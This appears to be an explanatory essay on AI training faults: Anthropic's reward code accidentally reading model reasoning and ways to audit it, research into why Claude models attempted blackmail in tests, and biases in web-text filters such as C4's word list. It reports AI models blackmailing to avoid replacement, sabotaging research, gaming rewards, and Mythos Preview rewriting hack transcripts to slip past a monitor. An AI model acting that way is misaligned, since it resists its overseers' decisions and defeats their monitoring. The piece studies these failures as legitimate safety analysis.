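Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model did its reinforcement learning in many environments, which are software packages containing tasks, tools for attempting them, and code that scores each attempt, or episode. The error gave the reward code in some environments access to the model's reasoning. It affected about 8% of episodes, in environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also affected 7.8% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model.

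Developers read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the reasoning affects the model's score, the model could learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic does not know whether the error had this effect.

The 8% measures how often the reward code had access to the reasoning, not how often the reasoning changed the reward. A script that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total returns the same score with or without the reasoning. But a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) can respond to anything in the text it scores. Preference models did receive the reasoning in some cases, but Anthropic does not say how many.

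Anthropic also listed a known exception to its rule. Some of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from transcripts of earlier models, and the filters that screened these transcripts had access to the reasoning. Such a filter can have much the same effect as a reward. Suppose 2% of the transcripts contain a certain kind of remark in the reasoning, and the filter discards nine out of ten of these. The remark then appears in about 0.2% of the remaining transcripts, and a model that imitates them will make it about a tenth as often as one trained on the unfiltered set.

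### Earlier errors

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, had already reported a separate and much smaller error. The reward signal had taken the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, disproportionately late in training. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The larger error affected at least 800 times as many episodes of the same model's training and went unnoticed for longer.

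In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, a model from 2025, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had put some pressure on the model's reasoning text, which probably made the model less likely to reveal harmful information there. The company had no strict policy against such pressure, and there had been internal miscommunications about it.

These came to light when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked whether it could confirm each one. One was that the model had received no negative reward directly on its chain of thought for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for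 details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

By December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had revised its system card for Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. It then accidentally broke this rule when training its next models. Anyone who relied on the Opus 4.6 documentation in February would have concluded that reward had depended on the reasoning in only a tiny fraction of episodes.

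### How the fault passes from model to model

Environments take a lot of work to build, so developers reuse them for the next model and add some new ones. If the scoring code in an old environment passes along the whole transcript when it should pass only the answer, it will do so for every model that trains there. This is the most likely reason the same error affected several models. The code repeats the error in each training run, so the error doesn't need to persist in any model's weights, and even a model built from an entirely new base model would be exposed to it.

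An environment that sends its grader too much text still produces plausible scores, and the model still improves, so engineers may not notice the error as quickly as they would notice a crash or a score of zero on every attempt.

The effects of a fault can also spread through training data. Anthropic started Opus 4.6's assistant training with reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, and also used earlier models' transcripts for Mythos Preview. Those earlier models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Like OpenAI's reused rollouts, transcripts from the affected models could pass on whatever those models learned from the error, even after Anthropic has corrected the reward code.

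### What Anthropic's checks caught

Before training, Anthropic reviews its environments for reward hacks (ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task) and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It found and fixed many problems this way. The company has not measured how effective the review is, but it knows some problematic environments got through. It thinks errors in building environments may have contributed to the reckless actions it saw from early versions of Mythos Preview.

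A separate review covered every environment but looked only for incentives to seek power. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview information about how each environment worked and asked it to score the environment against a rubric. No environment scored above 18 out of 100. Staff reviewed all those that scored above 5, as well as the 0.3% for which the automated evaluation kept failing. So a capable model had examined nearly all the environments, presumably including most of the faulty ones, for a different problem. With little extra work, Anthropic could also have asked it what text reached the reward code. The model might still have missed the error if the fault was in shared code it wasn't shown.

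Anthropic also monitors the training episodes themselves. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key component of this monitoring flagged about 90% of them often enough for Anthropic to treat them as severe. One hack it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it. In a harder test, Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them less conspicuous. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for severe.

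These results are evidence about misconduct by the model, but they have little bearing on the reward-code error. The monitor checks the model's actions, and a transcript doesn't show which parts of it the reward code received. Training data can also look clean when a model has other problems, such as the blackmail seen in tests, which Anthropic traces to pretraining.

### Redwood Research's criticism

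Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, criticised Anthropic's process in a post titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It argues that once Anthropic had noticed the smaller error, it should have reworked its development process to prevent a recurrence. Redwood estimates that a few person-hours should have been enough to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught faulty environments fairly reliably before training. It guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, but it calls this wild speculation.

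Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that an early version went into internal use on 24 February, within three weeks of the publication of the Opus 4.6 card. Much of the model's training must have taken place before the Opus 4.6 card was published, so a check introduced in response to the smaller error might have come too late to protect all of it. But the rule was older than that card, and Anthropic could have introduced a check along with the rule.

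Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on the reasoning being informative, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood Research therefore does not treat the errors as representative of the company's safety work, and thinks that Anthropic takes more care over its central safeguards. This is fair as a judgement of the company's general competence. However, Anthropic had said in 2025 that it was moving away from pressure on the reasoning partly so that it could rely on the reasoning more in future. That plan requires protecting the reasoning before the company starts to rely on it.

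OpenAI made a similar mistake in some recent models and found it with an automated system it built to scan past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

### Auditing reward inputs by sampling

The simplest audit is to read a random sample of the exact inputs that the reward code received. If an error affects a share p of episodes, a sample of n inputs contains no affected episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Redwood suggests a sample of 100. At that size, the chance of missing the 8% error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, but the chance of catching an error in 0.01% of episodes is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or only about 1%.

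To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance of success, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random inputs reveal the fault | Random inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The last row flatters the audit slightly, because the smaller error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes.

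The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty input in the sample. If the auditor overlooks half of them, the chance of missing the 8% error rises from 0.02% to about 1.7% (0.96¹⁰⁰), which is still small. But an auditor who doesn't know that the reasoning should be absent will probably miss the error however large the sample is. Redwood's estimate therefore applies only if someone has clearly told the auditor what to look for.

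### Sampling every environment

Random sampling is inefficient here because the faults were not spread randomly. An environment's scoring code usually treats all its episodes alike, so an error that affects 8% of all episodes may affect nearly every episode in some environments and none in the rest. The smaller error affected only one kind of task. An auditor can find such errors more efficiently by sampling from each environment separately.

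Suppose there are 2,000 environments, and one of them, which supplies 0.01% of the episodes, always passes the reasoning to its reward code. A random audit would have to read about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. Reading one input from each environment takes only 2,000 and is certain to find one, however rarely training uses that environment.

The advantage shrinks if the fault appears in only some of an environment's episodes, for example when a particular tool call triggers it. With the same budget of 30,000 inputs, the auditor can read 15 per environment. That gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in about 18% of one environment's episodes. For rarer faults, it helps to sample separately by type of task and by which part of the scoring code ran.

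Sampling by environment also works before training begins. Redwood points out that a developer may not have a representative sample of environments by then, but an auditor who checks each environment as it arrives doesn't need one. The auditor should repeat the check whenever the code changes, since an audit early in training could miss an error that mostly appears late, as the smaller error did.

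### The dependency test

Redwood also proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to read the inputs. The tester takes a recorded episode, replaces the reasoning with different text, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the reward code again. Write r(a, c) for the reward, where a is the model's actions and answer and c is its reasoning. Anthropic's rule requires that

r(a, c) = r(a, c′)

for any replacement reasoning c′. If the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, a single difference proves that the rule is broken. This is like replacing "goblin" with a duller word to see whether the Nerdy reward responds to it, except that here the replaced text should have no influence at all.

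A grading model may give different scores to the same input, so the tester has to score both versions repeatedly and compare the averages. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the changed reasoning shifts the average by half a point. With n scores for each version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n) points. If n is 72, that is 1/6 of a point, so the half-point shift is three standard errors and hard to mistake for noise.

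The replacement passages should include text that is likely to affect the score, such as an admission of cheating. A grader might mark down that admission but ignore ordinary reasoning. If the tester only replaces one bland passage with another, the score won't change and the environment will seem sound.

The tester can also put a random string into the reasoning and search for it in everything the reward code receives. This shows when the code has access to the reasoning, even if the reasoning doesn't measurably affect the score. The search can miss reasoning that is summarized before it reaches the grader, but the dependency test may still detect it. Both tests can run automatically on every environment, including old ones whose builders have moved to other teams.

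## Claude's blackmail tests: a pretraining default that later training missed

The blackmail that Claude models attempted in safety tests was harder to trace than the reward-code error, which an engineer could have found by reading the code. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic attributed the blackmail to what it calls pretraining misalignment, in which a model learns a behaviour solely from its pretraining text and later training fails to make it rare enough. On this account, the blackmail came from a default preference that nobody had chosen, and it lasted because no later stage of training countered it in the relevant circumstances.

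The experiments Anthropic published in May are good evidence that later training left a gap, but much weaker evidence about which text the behaviour came from.

### The test

The test became widely known in May 2025 with the safety report for Claude Opus 4. As Fortune (2025) described it, testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the decision was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. They designed the story to leave only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair.

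Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Opus 4. The test shows what the model tends to do in a situation that its safety training did not cover. Because the scenario offers so few alternatives, the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

### Three possible causes

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical version of Anthropic's account, considered three explanations:

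1. The training meant to teach good behaviour accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. The behaviour spilled over from other training, such as training for technical skills.
3. The safety training had a gap, so in situations like the test the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its safety data was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail test, the model works on its own, reading emails and sending messages.

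Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller, Haiku-class model. Misaligned actions became only slightly rarer, and the rate levelled off early. Safety training that did not cover the tested situation would produce this result. The result also counts against the first explanation, since rewards that favoured blackmail should have made it more common.

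Kutasov and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. They suggest that safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character, and that under other names the model relied more on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining. However, the model still sabotaged the research quite often under the name Claude. The result could also mean that post-training introduced the fault and then suppressed it only for Claude.

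In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning environments built around harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the tests improved somewhat faster than without the additions. This is direct evidence that safety training in plain chats transferred poorly to other settings.

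### Training that reduced the behaviour

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. They measured it with three honeypots, which are tests that offer a model a tempting way to misbehave. The three tested for blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across these tests.

The researchers tried to fix this by training on similar situations. They generated about 10,000 transcripts, or some 30 million tokens, and used a language model to discard any in which the assistant misbehaved. Fine-tuning on the rest lowered the rate only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even worse, probably because that model was bad at judging conduct in these situations.

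They had more success when they changed how the assistant explained its good behaviour. They generated the responses with system prompt instructions about openness, respect for rules and deference to human decisions, then removed these instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, whereas earlier ones had tended to ignore the temptation. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

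A quite different dataset worked even better for its size. It consists of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain by misbehaving.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
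| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered most. In the last step of preparing this data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

The advice data also consisted of chats, yet it helped far more per token than transcripts of the test situation, which complicates the explanation about chat-only training. The safety data's content seems to have been as much of a problem as its format.

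Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative. By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the evaluation, but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never attempted blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those honeypots.

Anthropic's other approach was synthetic document training, which continues a base model's training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. In one experiment, 14 million tokens of stories about AI characters who follow the constitution significantly reduced misalignment, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. A larger collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (This baseline is a different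 model on a single test, so it is not comparable with the 22% above.)

To see whether such gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three had first trained on constitutional documents, and two of those then trained on higher-quality chat data. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead in both the honeypots and a broader automated assessment, so the gains from the documents and better chat data lasted at least through training with a similar aim.

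### From a repair to a cause

Anthropic's public explanation went further than the technical one. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail behavior was internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. They report no experiment that removed such text from pretraining.

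The fall in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% after training on new stories does not show that old stories caused the behaviour. In the formula for successive stages of training, this fall corresponds to a term of about −2.1 in the log-odds of blackmail. A term of that size would lower the rate just as much if the tendency had come from a coding reward or a batch of fine-tuning examples.

The control was also rather weak. In the experiment with stories alone, the comparison model was trained on no extra documents. A comparison with a model trained on the same number of tokens of fiction without any AI characters would have shown how much of the improvement came from the stories' content. Kutasov and colleagues say they are uncertain which features of the stories matter.

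They also take the reinforcement learning runs as evidence against both accidental rewards and spillover, because misalignment fell during these runs even in the baseline model. But the runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness. If training on long technical tasks teaches a model to pursue its goal by any available means, a run without such tasks could not reveal it. Spillover therefore remains largely untested as an explanation.

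The 65% rate of attempted blackmail is itself better evidence for pretraining. The comparison model seems to have had only pretraining and a small amount of general fine-tuning, which suggests that the full post-training was not needed to produce the behaviour. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the fine-tuning transcripts came from Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, and reused transcripts can carry habits into a new model, as happened with the goblins.

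Even if the tendency did come from pretraining, it need not have come from stories about evil machines. Kutasov and colleagues publish some reasoning from a version of the test in which the model had the goal of serving American interests. It noted that decommissioning would end its ability to pursue this goal, called the use of the affair an "ethical gray area", and went ahead. A model could learn to reason like this from political thrillers or from any text in which people pursue a goal ruthlessly. (It can't have learned it from Anthropic's 2025 study of such tests, since the company had pretrained the models used in these experiments before publishing that study.)

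Anthropic could narrow this down without pretraining a large model again. If it has kept intermediate versions of the Claude 4 models, it could fine-tune each one just enough to follow the conversation, then give it the blackmail test. A blackmail rate that was high from the start and stayed level would support the third explanation, while a rise during technical training would support the second.

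### Pretraining with different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment missing from Anthropic's account, though on much smaller models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For others, they added machine-written documents to the ordinary text, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. In some runs, these documents appeared throughout training and made up about 1% of the text. In others, the documents appeared only in the final billion tokens and made up half of them. All the models then received the same SFT and preference tuning.

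The researchers measured misalignment with questions that offered two actions. In one question, a model designing its successor could either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions related to the added documents. The post-trained models had no system prompt.

| Text about AI | Base model | After SFT and preference tuning |
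|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1% | 15% |

The first two rows support Anthropic's account, because a model trained on less text about AI chose misaligned actions less often. After the later training, this difference shrank to four percentage points. But it was still about ten points when the system prompt identified the model as an AI assistant, which fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model how AI systems behave.

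But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a good deal of technical writing about machine learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil AI. Random guessing would produce a rate of 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may reflect a weaker preference for the aligned answer more than an attraction to the misaligned one. The 74% is clearer evidence that descriptions of bad behaviour can make a model choose it.

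After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining was better aligned than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When the same kind of document came at the end, misalignment remained higher than normal. The amount of evil-AI text therefore predicts the finished model's behaviour poorly unless one also knows when the model read it and what came afterwards.

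Tice and colleagues also added documents about well-behaved AI to the filtered text, and the base model's misalignment fell from 31% to 4%. The filtered text contained very little about evil AI, so the added documents had little to counteract. This bears directly on Anthropic's inference, because good examples can evidently improve a model whether or not bad examples caused its faults.

The two groups also disagree about fiction. Tice and colleagues tried long stories, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, and found them much less effective than short, direct accounts of AI systems in difficult situations. Kutasov and colleagues found stories effective. Anthropic's stories often describe a character's reasons and inner state, and its models are probably better at applying a story's lesson elsewhere. In the smaller experiment,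 the direct accounts also had an advantage because they closely resembled the test questions.

Tice and colleagues trained each mixture only once and used no reinforcement learning. Models of this size also cannot handle a test as complex as the blackmail scenario. Their experiment shows that text about AI can influence such choices, but not how much of Claude's blackmail it explains.

### How early personas form

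A model that reverts to a villain's behaviour must first have learned to write like a villain. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined when Olmo 3 7B learned to do this. The model's developers had released intermediate versions from throughout pretraining, and the researchers prompted each one to write about a character with a trait such as evil, then about one with the opposite trait. The difference between the model's average internal activations in the two cases is a persona vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes should make the trait stronger.

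The vectors worked after only 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Even vectors from very early versions of the model could push the finished assistant towards a trait, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final direction (1 would mean the same direction).

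Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that SFT did little to weaken evil or sycophancy. Both dropped with preference tuning, but the vectors still worked afterward. This fits the view that later training makes a character less likely to appear without removing the model's ability to produce it.

However, a persona vector shows what a model can do when steered, while the blackmail tests concern what it does by default. The characters in the persona vector experiments were also not AI systems. If a model learns to play villains so early from ordinary text, removing stories about evil AI would probably leave that ability intact. Such stories may matter more for linking villainy to AI systems in particular. The better behaviour under the name Claude suggests that later training can weaken that link for one character while leaving it in place for others.

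### What survives later training

Anthropic's documents kept their effect through reinforcement learning that also rewarded good behaviour. This is an easy test of whether the effect lasts, because if training adds the same amount to every model's log-odds of behaving well, a model that was more likely to behave well before training will still be more likely to afterwards. Training that ignores the behaviour is a harder test, and training that rewards the opposite behaviour is harder still.

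Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. They trained models on documents about different behavioural specifications, then fine-tuned them on the same examples, and the models ended up with different values.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such an effect can be fragile. They trained base models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about fictional dispatchers, who choose which crew to send on a trading voyage. In some documents the dispatchers followed a charter of rules, and in others they maximised profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on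 the charter documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had been trained on 190 million tokens about it. The other 98% of the examples didn't show which motive should win, so the 164 were the only later evidence on that question. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

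Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence even without conflicting examples. In a Gemma model that did not write out its reasoning, the documents raised charter-following choices by 34% after SFT, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on tasks where both motives earned the same reward. The ideal formula would predict no such loss. Perhaps picking the cheapest crew, which always earned the reward in training, was easier to learn than applying several rules.

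Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the hardest case by rewarding a model for the opposite of what it had learned. They first used synthetic documents, SFT and reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow constitutions with five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as maths problems.

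The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models trained on a constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps and had caught up by 120. The training on the constitution still affected how they reasoned, even though it no longer prevented the harm. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply, for instance because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

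A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models again learned to cheat, but on unrelated written tasks they still cheated about half as often as the original model. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training partly survives in behaviour that later rewards do not discourage, which may explain why Anthropic saw its gains persist. But later reinforcement learning often weakened a preference for America, which one rule had taught the models, even when it did not reward the opposite. A preference for certain cheeses, taught by the same constitutions, mostly survived.

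Training for technical skills may also erode some dispositions. Khursheed and colleagues cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* as evidence that some effects of alignment documents fade during later training for capabilities. But Tice and colleagues found that misalignment rates barely changed after further fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Tice and colleagues did comparatively little supervised training.

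The studies also disagree about whether it helps to give reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found that responses that explained good conduct worked much better than responses that only showed it. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or none at all, and found little difference. Before any opposing rewards, two of their three models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in a version of the agentic misalignment evaluation. Their reasons may have been poor, since one constitution based its rule against harm on America's interest in leading the world in AI. In Anthropic's better responses, the assistant also worked through the particular dilemma before choosing what to do, rather than just stating a reason for a rule.

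## Web-text filters: what the C4 word list and its successors removed

The researchers who followed up Claude's blackmail tests could study the documents they had added to a model's training. Text that a filter removes is harder to study because it is missing from the finished training set. Filters also spread easily because developers reuse each other's cleaning scripts and corpora (large collections of text). A rule someone wrote for one purpose can still determine which text models are trained on years later.

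One well-documented example is the list of banned words used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a 2019 collection of English web text used to train several well-known models.

### From web pages to training text

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers process it in several steps, though not always in the same order.

An extraction program separates a page's main text from its menus, adverts and code. A language detector then estimates the probability that the page is in the target language. C4 required a probability of at least 0.99 for English. Dolma 3, the corpus for the Olmo 3 models, requires 0.65, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). These thresholds aren't directly comparable because the two corpora use different detectors. However, a strict threshold tends to remove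 pages that mix languages or use a dialect the detector handles badly.

Simple rules remove pages that look like rubbish. For example, *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, drops pages with fewer than 50 words, which probably removes many short poems. Word lists remove pages with offensive vocabulary. Deduplication removes copies, so a text reprinted on hundreds of sites counts about as much as one that appeared once. Quality classifiers score pages for how well written or useful they seem, and safety filters remove pages on dangerous subjects.

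*Olmo 3* (2025) started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about web addresses, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original.

Each step involves a judgement about which text is worth learning from. Someone who reads the finished corpus can't tell whether a subject is rare because few people write about it or because a rule removed it. C4's word list did leave one clue, since a corpus of 156 billion tokens would normally include the word "sex", but only someone who searched for the word would notice it was missing.

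### The C4 word list

C4's creators took one month of Common Crawl and kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false match would remove only one suggestion rather than a whole page.

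*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430.

The rule removes a page for a single listed word, which explains at least part of this difference. If each token has a probability q of being on the list, a page of n tokens survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 10,000, the rule removes about 3% of pages with 300 tokens and 26% of pages with 3,000, even though both use listed words at the same rate.

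Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The rest were the kind of text that C4's creators wanted to remove.

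The audit also estimated which variety of English each page used, with a statistical model trained on tweets and US census data.

| Most likely variety of English | Documents that the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These figures are rough. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check texts that the same model had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the texts the model had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without them were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Deas and colleagues also used a different program to look for 17 grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be driving", and found that the word list had made all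 of them rarer. So the list probably removed African American Language disproportionately, but 42% may be well off the true rate.

The dialect was already rare before the list was applied, so the list was not the main reason C4 contained so little of it. Deas and colleagues found that it made up 0.11% of documents before the list was applied and 0.07% after.

Google's T5 and Switch Transformer models were trained on C4. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, is a fine-tuned version of T5, so the word list also filtered its pretraining data, even though its developers never handled the corpus. Dodge and colleagues argue that such models will do worse on text by and about the groups whose pages the list removed. This is plausible, but they did not train a model without the list for comparison, so their audit is good evidence of what the list removed but not of how much this changed any model.

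In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran the same list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that filters had flagged. That figure doesn't apply to filtered text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

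### What a quality classifier counts as good writing

A quality classifier needs examples of good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to tell a reference collection from ordinary web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using equal amounts of web text and reference text. The reference text came from Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a text x the score

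P(x) = p_ref(x) / ( p_ref(x) + p_web(x) )

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding x in the reference collection and on the web. A text that is ten times as likely in the reference collection scores 10/11, or 91%, whether or not it is true. "Quality" here means resemblance to whatever the developers chose as a reference.

Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher average scores, but each effect was modest. Scores rose by about one point with each doubling of local home values, and the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

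The scores bore little relation to other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. For essays from English-language exams, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

Newer classifiers use different reference texts. Dolma 3's classifier learned from explanations on Reddit, a set of instructions with answers, and two sets of chatbot conversations. Bhatia and colleagues found that the GPT-3.5 answers in one of those conversation sets, WildChat, were mostly neutral on political and moral topics. Web pages that read like a chatbot's answers will tend to score well, so some of a chatbot's manner could enter a base model before anyone trains it as an assistant. An engineer tracing such a default would probably check the fine-tuning data before the filter.

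Other developers, including those of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, have a language model grade a sample of pages and then train a classifier on the grades. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) notes that the grading model's training and design influence the grades. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, about a thirtieth of its share in the broader FineWeb corpus. Of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested on web text, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English.

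### Filters in recent corpora

*FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely the same, and FineWeb still applies C4's quality rules. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model for phones whose developers still use rules and word lists to remove profane content. Olmo 3's developers instead apply a blocklist to web addresses, which spares a medical page that uses a banned word but removes everything on a listed site.

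Some teams have tested the rules they inherited and changed them. Dolma's filter discards a page if more than half of its lines lack end punctuation, but *DeGenTWeb* (2026) dropped this criterion after finding that it removed many valid pages. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, the developers read the pages that their quality threshold had rejected and found that most were genuine news, recipes and stock-market reports. Apparent gambling words were mostly false alarms, such as the "bet" in "Betondan" (Turkish for "from concrete"). The developers then lowered the threshold.

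Documentation is much better than it was for C4, at least for open corpora. The Olmo 3 team published the number of documents left after its main steps and released its classifiers, and *FineWeb2* lists its thresholds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the amount of text left after each stage for several kinds of web page. This detail lets outsiders repeat the filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* ran Dolma 3's rules on pages with planted comments, and 28.8% of them survived the first set of rules.

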